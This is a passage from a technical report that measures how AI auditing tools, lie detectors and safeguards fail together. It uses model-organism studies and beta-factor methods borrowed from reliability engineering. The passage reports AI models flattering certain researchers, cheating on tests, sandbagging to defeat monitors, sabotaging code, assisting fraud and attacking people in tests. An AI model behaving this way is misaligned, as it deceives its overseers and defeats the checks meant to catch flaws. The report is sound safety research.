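|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 47 of 64 runs | 23 of 64 runs | 26% |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 4 of 64 runs | 27 of 64 runs | 3% |
| Average | 40% | 39% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 15.6 percent, so the two tools both miss slightly less often than they would if their misses were independent. Two chat runs would both miss 27 percent of the time, because chat nearly always finds one behaviour and usually misses the other. Replacing the second chat run with a Petri run almost halves how often both runs miss, even though Petri does slightly worse than chat across all 56 models. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours to show that the tools find different things, so the result probably doesn't hold for all 14 behaviours.

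On other behaviours, many tools fail together. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Chatting with the models rarely revealed this, and none of the five tools that use the models' internal states helped. Three of the five read those states on the same 50 generic prompts, which may never have activated the behaviour. A tool that had the flawed models write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models, because those models invented users who worked at Anthropic.

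The tools also share an investigator, which can miss a flaw even when a tool provides good evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. Another tool pointed to programming tests in a model that cheated on them, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. The benchmark counts both as misses with the tool, although the failure lay in the investigator, which all 13 configurations share. To estimate how the tools themselves depend on one another, an analyst would have to model the investigator separately, like a shared power supply.

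### Joint weaknesses of lie detectors

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at AISI. They trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, but report those results only in groups. For 32 ordinary models instructed to lie, they publish each detector's accuracy on each model, which is enough to tabulate which detectors do poorly on the same models.

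The table below uses three of the detectors: a probe called Apollo, a second probe that reads the model's internal states while the model answers whether it lied, and an AI judge that reads the model's reasoning and answers. A detector counts as weak on a model if its balanced accuracy is below 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the detector classifies correctly.

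| Detectors that were weak on the model | Models | Share of models with any weak detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | – |
| One | 5 | 33% |
| Two | 7 | 47% |
| All three | 3 | 20% |

All three detectors were weak on three models, compared with about 0.6 expected if their weaknesses were independent. The Apollo probe was weak on eight models, and the other probe was weak on all eight, compared with an expected 3.75. The 0.80 cut-off for weakness is arbitrary, but at 0.75 the two probes still share four weak models, compared with an expected 1.6.

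This is probably because all the detectors work better on more capable models, and most of the models that defeated both probes are small or old. A developer that audits only its newest model might therefore see less dependence. The table also shows only that the detectors are weak on the same models. Showing that they miss the same lies would require each detector's result for each answer.

On the 13 model organisms, Apollo's median accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance. The other probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and a detector based on answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Part of this may come from the alarm thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that each detector flagged 1 percent of the same ordinary chat answers. Apollo still scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75 percent of the time, so its scores contained some information that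 was lost when the threshold was applied. Different thresholds might remove some of the joint misses, but with more false alarms.

The AI judge did best, at 0.82, partly because of how Cooney and colleagues selected the cases. To be sure that a model was lying, they kept only answers where its written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. This removed many of the cases that a judge of written reasoning would miss, including any that another detector would also miss. An engineer would make the same mistake by seeding a program only with bugs that one of the testers had already found.

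### Twenty flawed models and three methods

Suppose researchers plant a different flaw in each of 20 models and try three detection methods on all of them.

| Methods that missed the flaw | Models |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Transcripts only | 1 |
| Prompting only | 2 |
| Probe only | 3 |
| Transcripts and prompting | 2 |
| Prompting and probe | 1 |
| All three | 2 |

Reading transcripts missed 5 flaws, prompting missed 7 and the probe missed 6. Of the 11 flaws that at least one method missed, all three missed 2, or 18 percent (95 percent interval, about 2 to 52 percent). Unlike an alpha factor, this share includes misses that coincided by chance.

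All three methods missed the flaw in the same two of the 20 models, or 10 percent, with an interval from about 1 to 32 percent. If the methods failed independently, the expected rate would be the product of their separate miss rates (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.30), which is 2.6 percent, or about half a model in 20. The observed rate is nearly four times that, but independent methods would still produce two or more joint misses about 10 percent of the time. With 200 models and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 6 to 15 percent, which would rule out independence.

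A developer may care more about what the probe adds to the other two methods. Transcripts and prompting missed the same four flaws, and the probe caught only two of them. Its miss rate where it is needed is 50 percent, compared with 30 percent overall, although four cases are far too few for a reliable figure.

### Why 20 variants may count as two

These intervals assume that the 20 models are independent cases. If all of them come from one base model and one training recipe, the recipe can affect every result. Sheshadri and colleagues found such a problem in the first version of their models. Some of the data for one method of training against confession mistakenly ended with a message from the user, so the models learned to invent users' replies. Models trained with that method, half of the 56 models, produced 2,235 of the 2,240 transcripts flagged for this fault. The researchers corrected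 the data and retrained the models.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with an effective sample size. If n results have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results.

| Correlation between the variants' results | Effective number of models out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
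| 0.5 | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand variants would count as only two independent cases. The smaller effective sample matters most when a test finds no joint misses. The 95 percent upper limit on the joint miss rate would then be 14 percent with 20 independent models, but about 51 percent if correlation reduced the effective number to 4.2.

Nobody appears to have published this correlation for a large set of model organisms, but Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence in *The Model Organism Lottery* that it can be high. They used seven training methods to plant the same three harmless quirks and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How easily four detection methods found a quirk still depended heavily on the training method, the training data and the base model. When they repeated the training for one quirk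 with the data in a different order, the results barely changed. Changing a training recipe can therefore add much more evidence than repeating it, which adds little.

Researchers who can make 20 models should therefore spread them over many flaws, recipes and base models. If they make two models with each of ten unrelated recipes, and the correlation within each pair is 0.5, the effective number of independent models is 20 / 1.5, or about 13.

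Each tool in AuditBench has 56 × 16 = 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours in one base model. Repeating runs helps to distinguish flaws a tool misses by chance from those it misses consistently, but it does not test the tool on new flaws.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Critics argue that planted flaws are too easy to detect because narrow training leaves traces that a natural flaw would not. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that one training choice made methods that read internal states unrealistically effective. Szablewski and colleagues planted quirks more realistically by mixing the data for a quirk into a stage of the model's normal training. A tool that describes internal states in words identified the quirk about 11 percent of the time in these models, compared with 41 percent across all their directly trained models. If several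 methods rely on the same traces, they would all detect planted flaws but could all miss natural ones.

Some planted flaws may also be mislabeled. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish after such training as before it.

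If an attempt to plant a flaw fails but the model is still labelled as flawed, every method is recorded as missing the flaw, which makes the methods look more dependent than they are. In the example with 20 models, two failed plantings would be enough to explain both joint misses.

Artificial flaws are not always easier to find, however. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule and found that training had damaged them, with their written reasoning scoring less than half as natural as the original model's. When the researchers planted the same rules with a gentler method, one detection tool tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage from training can therefore make a flaw harder to find with one method, while traces of the training make it easier to find with another. This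 would distort the measured dependence in ways that are hard to predict.

The best argument for planted flaws is that researchers can make them harder to detect than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that learned to do so by accident, because they don't need to reason about sandbagging in writing. A developer whose methods catch the trained models has some reason to expect those methods to catch clumsier ones. But a natural sandbagger could also adapt to the audit, for instance by recognising it as a test, which a model locked with a simple password does not do.

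Researchers can partly settle the dispute by studying flaws that nobody planted. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which training on a narrow subject made models misbehave well beyond it. Three models trained on medical, financial or sports material gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those subjects 27 to 35 percent of the time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in test scenarios. The researchers designed the scenarios but had not trained the models to behave this way. The Claude model that attacked real people during an AISI test is another example of a flaw that nobody planted.

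Researchers could run the same detection methods on planted flaws and on similar natural ones. If methods that work well together on planted flaws also do so on natural ones, planted flaws are a more credible substitute. But natural flaws cannot replace planted ones entirely, because researchers know of a natural flaw only if somebody has detected it. A collection of natural flaws therefore leaves out those that every method misses, as incident reports do.

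The critics have the better case against using detection rates from one set of model organisms to predict the rates for ordinary models. Their objections are weaker when the aim is to find weaknesses that detection methods share. The sandbagging game showed that a model can defeat both transcript reading and prompting by imitating a weaker model, and a developer can act on that finding without knowing how often models would do this naturally.

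### What the counts can and cannot estimate

With enough varied models, this design can be used to estimate how often one detection method misses a flaw that another has missed. The estimate applies to the kinds of flaw, base models and training recipes in the sample, at a stated false-alarm rate. AuditBench cannot be used to measure that rate because it contains no benign models. False alarms mattered in the sandbagging game, where the blue team suspected Oak but was about as suspicious of all three benign models, so its suspicion was weak evidence of a flaw.

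Model organisms cannot show how often ordinary training produces a flaw, because researchers decide how many flawed models to make. Suppose three methods together miss 10 percent of flaws. If 1 in 10 new models has a flaw, 1 in 100 will have a flaw that the audit misses. If 1 in 1,000 has a flaw, only 1 in 10,000 will, even though the detection results are the same.

Developers could estimate the total number of natural flaws, as engineers do in error seeding, by publishing how many their audits find alongside the detection rate for planted flaws. The estimate would depend on how much harder natural flaws are to find, so a developer could report a range by repeating the calculation with natural flaws assumed to be as easy to find as planted ones, half as easy and a tenth as easy.

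## Expert judgement and borrowed values

Engineers often need a beta factor for equipment that has no failure records. They can score the design against a checklist, borrow a value from similar equipment, or try several values and see whether their conclusion changes. An AI developer could use any of these methods today. None of the methods adds evidence of how often the safeguards fail together, so the results are only as good as the judgements and borrowed data behind them.

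### From checklist answers to a beta factor

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for estimating beta factors. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) reports that the checklist in the current edition, from 2010, has 37 questions in eight groups, such as separation, diversity and training. The standards body IEC (1997) included the scores and worked examples in a draft of an earlier edition.

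The questions concern redundant copies of a system, called channels. Each yes earns points in one or both of two columns. The X column is for measures that work better if the system also tests itself automatically, and the Y column is for the rest. These are some of the scores for the processors that decide whether to act:

| Question | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Do the channels use different electrical technologies, such as electronics and relays? | 7.0 | – |
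| Do different people maintain each channel at different times? | 2.5 | – |
| Have the designers had training in common-cause failures? | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Do engineers analyse all field failures and use the results in the design? | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Has the system passed tests for all relevant environmental influences? | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The analyst adds up the points and looks up the beta factor. It is 5 percent for a score below 45, 2 percent from 45 to 70, 1 percent from 70 to 120, and 0.5 percent above that. For sensors and actuators, the values range from 10 percent to 1 percent.

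Many shared causes do not disable every channel at the same moment. Rising heat, for example, may stop one channel some minutes before the other. If a self-test detects the first failure and shuts the equipment down, the second failure no longer matters. The checklist gives credit for this by multiplying the X points by up to three. The draft compares channels that use different technologies with identical ones:

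| | Different technologies | Identical channels |
|---|---|---|
| X points | 33.5 | 21 |
| Y points | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Score without self-tests (X + Y) | 59 | 44.5 |
| Beta factor | 2% | 5% |
| Score with the best self-tests (3X + Y) | 126 | 86.5 |
| Beta factor for failures the self-tests detect | 0.5% | 1% |

If the self-tests detect 99 percent of dangerous failures in the identical channels, the shared proportion is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 5%, or 1.04 percent. The IEC allows the lower 1% rate for detected failures only if a shutdown is sure to follow before the other channels fail. OpenAI would not have qualified for that rate with the alert of 27 June 2026, because on-call staff let the test continue.

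The result looks more precise than it is. The identical channels are half a point short of the next band, so one more favourable answer could cut their beta factor from 5 to 2 percent. The draft's table of examples lists both 2 and 5 percent for a score of 44.5.

The IEC says it knew of no data for calibrating the method, so it based the scores in its tables on engineering judgement rather than failure counts. The approach goes back to a method R. A. Humphreys published in 1987, in which reliability engineers weighted eight factors by importance. The highest value on Humphreys's scale is 30 percent, compared with 5 or 10 percent on the IEC's.

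Govardhan Rao and colleagues object that the standard does not explain its individual scores, which leaves no principled way to add a question. They propose 33 more questions and a formula for the beta factor, with a maximum of 10 percent if the industry's safety culture is strong, 20 percent if it is moderate and 30 percent if it is poor. With the same checklist answers, a strong rating gives a third of the beta factor that a poor rating gives.

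The checklist also leaves out software, the part of these systems that most resembles AI. A draft of the standard's third edition by IEC (2025) says that modelling software failures is impracticable and warns users not to treat the result as covering them. The draft still describes beta-factor methods for hardware-related failures. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists the third edition as expected in early 2027.

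### Scoring software

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) adapted Humphreys's method to software in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* because nuclear operators had too few data on shared software failures. An analyst grades eight factors from A (poor) to E (ideal), converts each grade into points and divides the total by a fixed number to get the beta factor. The adapted version raises the highest possible beta factor from 0.3 to 0.999 and gives the most weight to diversity and to whether the components receive the same inputs.

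They applied both versions to eight identical processors in a system that shuts down a reactor.

| Factor | Hardware grade and points | Software grade and points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | B+, 212 | A, 23,976 |
| Separation (hardware) or input similarity (software) | E, 8 | A+, 10,112 |
| Understanding | A, 1,800 | A, 7,992 |
| Five other factors together | 297 | 838 |
| Total | 2,317 | 42,918 |
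| Divided by | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| **Beta factor** | **0.045** | **0.429** |

The software figure should be higher, because all eight processors run the same program, but the size of the difference depends on the weights and the maximum that the researchers chose. A single grade can also dominate the total. Changing the hardware's grade for understanding from an A to a C would lower its beta factor from 0.045 to 0.012.

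The method is called "modified" because a component can belong to several groups, each with its own beta factor. Each pair of these processors shares a set of sensors, so it forms a smaller group with a software beta factor of 0.568. Adding the 0.429 for the group of all eight gives 0.997, so the model treats only 0.3 percent of a processor's software failures as independent. If the beta factors add up to more than 1, the analyst has to scale them down.

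The rule for combining judgements also affects the estimate. In another method from 1987, an analyst scores 19 defences between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores to get a beta factor. Shorthill and colleagues point out that a system with 18 very weak defences (0.99 each) and one good one (0.1) gets a beta factor of only 0.083. Because adding defences can only lower the result, an AI developer that used this method could reduce its estimated dependence by listing more safeguards, however weak.

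### Borrowed values compared with records

Researchers have tested borrowed values directly in the oil and gas industry. A 2013 handbook used in Norway gave beta factors of 5 to 7 percent for common safety equipment. Such values came mostly from expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) checked them against about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations. They counted dangerous failures that had stayed hidden until a test or a real demand.

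| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Part of a shared event | Beta factor in 2013 | Suggested new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The new values for the seven equipment groups are 11 to 20 percent, two to four times the old ones. All exceed 10 percent, the highest value the IEC checklist allows for sensors and actuators, so even the worst possible answers would have produced too low a figure.

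The new values are also uncertain. In the records for level transmitters, 54 units failed, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two units. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24 percent. Another formula, which counts each shared event as two failures, gives 13 percent. The reviewers also counted failures as shared when the components belonged to different systems, which tends to inflate the result. However, their suggested values are only about half the raw shares, so this way of counting is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Rates also varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups.

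Nuclear data show how much dependence varies within one industry. In *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, Zhang, Atwood and Ma (2023) split the generic US prior into separate ones for different types of component, using the same 1997–2015 data. For groups of two, the averages are:

| Prior | Share of failure events that disable both | Relative to the generic prior |
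|---|---|---|
| Generators | 0.0079 | 0.4 |
| Pumps | 0.0112 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 0.0205 | 1 |
| Valves | 0.0354 | 1.7 |
| Strainers | 0.0968 | 4.7 |

The detailed tables show strainers at 3.5 to 4.7 times the generic prior, depending on group size, although published summaries put them only two to three times higher than the prior. For pairs, the strainer figure is 12 times the generator figure.

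Enough records can correct a poor prior. Switching from the generic prior to the valve prior raises the starting value for a pair of valves by 73 percent. The final estimate changes by only 2 percent for motor-operated valves, which have plentiful records, but rises by 69 percent for safety valves that fail to open, for which Zhang and colleagues had hardly any. Ma and colleagues plan to use the component-specific priors in the next US update.

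### Carrying a value over to AI

A developer with no records of joint failures is in the same position as the analysts of safety valves, except that nobody knows which component its safeguards resemble. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous case in 100. The generator prior corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.016, so both would miss the same case about 2.5 times in 10,000. The strainer prior corresponds to about 0.18, which gives 18 times in 10,000.

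Strainers probably fail together so often because debris in the same water can clog them all. Safeguards that screen the same request also share an input, but Yang's measurements show that this is an unreliable guide to how often they fail together. The two AI judges in that test had a beta factor of about 0.46, far above the strainer value, while the fixed rules and the AI judge had one close to zero, so no single borrowed value would have been right for both pairs.

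The scoring table for software does little better. Safeguards that all receive the same input get the worst grade for input similarity, which alone contributes 0.24 to the beta factor. With middling grades for the six factors other than diversity, the total is 0.26 for completely different software and 0.50 for identical software. The beta factor for the two AI judges is within this range, but the one for the fixed rules and the AI judge is below it, probably no more than about 0.15 even after allowing for the small sample. The method's designers intended it for identical components, so this mismatch doesn't show that it fails at its intended use, but it shows the danger of using it elsewhere.

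These comparisons give developers reason to distrust a borrowed value of 5 percent in particular. It was too low for the oil and gas equipment and far too low for the two AI judges, although it may look cautious because it is well above zero.

### Comparing alignment techniques by argument

Dung and Mai compare alignment techniques using argument instead of failure counts. They think seven conditions could defeat a technique, including sudden jumps in ability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and dangerous generalisation, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training.

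| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal states | 2 | 0 |
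| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into parts for weaker models | 2 | 0 |

The three techniques that need the fewest extra resources to add to current training, the two kinds of feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five failure conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these but would require substantial resources or limit what the system can do. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, which could make every technique except Scientist AI fail. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research into combining debate with representation engineering, though they note that debate has not yet been shown to work in a highly capable general system.

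They describe their analysis as exploratory, and some entries in their table could easily change. For example, they list iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Following the text would raise its count of failure modes from two to four.

The matrix also contains no probabilities. A condition counts if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, whether that chance is 2 percent or 90 percent, and the matrix doesn't show how likely the condition is to arise. Suppose each condition has a 5 percent chance of arising, independently of the others. At least one of the six conditions that AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share would then arise 26 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the one condition that debate and representation engineering share, so the second pair looks much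 safer.

Suppose that dangerous generalisation has a 20 percent chance and each of the other conditions has a 1 percent chance. The figures become 24 and 20 percent, so the advantage almost disappears even though the matrix has not changed. The matrix therefore cannot show where a real set of techniques lies between full independence and full dependence. It is more useful for choosing which combinations to test.

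### Trying several beta factors

Sensitivity analysis avoids the need to choose one beta factor. The analyst repeats the calculation with several and checks whether the decision changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of digital controls includes a table of such results for a digital safety system. For two safeguards with the same miss rate p and a beta factor β, the joint miss rate is βp + ((1 − β)p)². The table gives the number of cases both would miss per million dangerous cases.

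| Miss rate of each safeguard | Independent | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 10,801 | 18,100 | 52,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 | 5,025 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 11 | 101 | 500 |

Dependence matters more as safeguards improve. A beta factor of 0.01 increases joint misses by only 8 percent for two poor safeguards, but multiplies them by 11 for two very good ones. Improving both safeguards from 1 miss in 100 to 1 in 1,000 would cut joint misses a hundredfold if the safeguards were independent, but only about tenfold with a beta factor of 0.1 or 0.5.

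The table can also show what a developer needs to measure. Suppose each safeguard misses 1 case in 100 and the developer will accept at most 2,000 joint misses per million. The system passes with a beta factor of 0.01 or 0.1 and fails with 0.5. The dividing line is about 0.19, so the developer only needs to know whether the second safeguard misses fewer than 20 percent of the cases that get past the first. If the second safeguard catches 14 such cases out of 14, the developer can conclude that it does, with 95 percent confidence. Finding 14 misses by the first safeguard should take about 1,400 dangerous test cases.

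Developers can also ask experts for the missing value. Questions about frequencies are easier to answer than questions about correlations, so a developer could ask how many of 100 dangerous requests that get past the filter would also get past the monitor. Suppose three experts' answers correspond to beta factors of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Averaging the three joint miss rates in the middle row gives 2,101 per million, just over the limit. Taking the geometric mean of the beta factors (0.079) and then calculating the joint miss rate gives about 880 per million, well under the limit. Whether the system passes would depend on the averaging method, so the developer should publish all three answers.

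### Whether to publish such numbers

One argument for publishing a range is that a developer who leaves dependence out is still assuming a value for it. Multiplying the miss rates of two safeguards sets the beta factor to zero, the most optimistic choice short of claiming that the safeguards complement each other. A published range lets critics see and dispute the assumption. It can also show that a modest test would settle the matter, as with the 14 cases above. Hauge and colleagues add that working through a checklist may encourage companies to take specific measures against shared failures.

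The argument against using expert judgement and borrowed values is that readers tend to remember the number and forget where it came from. A figure of 1.04 percent looks like a measurement even though every score behind it was a judgement. The handbook values for oil and gas could also be used in calculations before anyone had checked them against a large set of field records, and Hauge and colleagues conclude that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic. A range can also mislead if it is too narrow. For that equipment, a range of 2 to 10 percent would have looked wide but excluded all seven of the new values.

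The second argument is a strong reason to avoid single values and narrow ranges, but it does not justify leaving dependence out. A developer can publish a wide range, say which values come from measurement and which from judgement, and give the beta factor at which its decision would change. For two AI-based safeguards, the range should extend to at least 0.5 until the developer has tested that pair, because Yang measured a value close to that. If the system is acceptable only with a beta factor below 0.05, expert judgement alone cannot justify relying on it.
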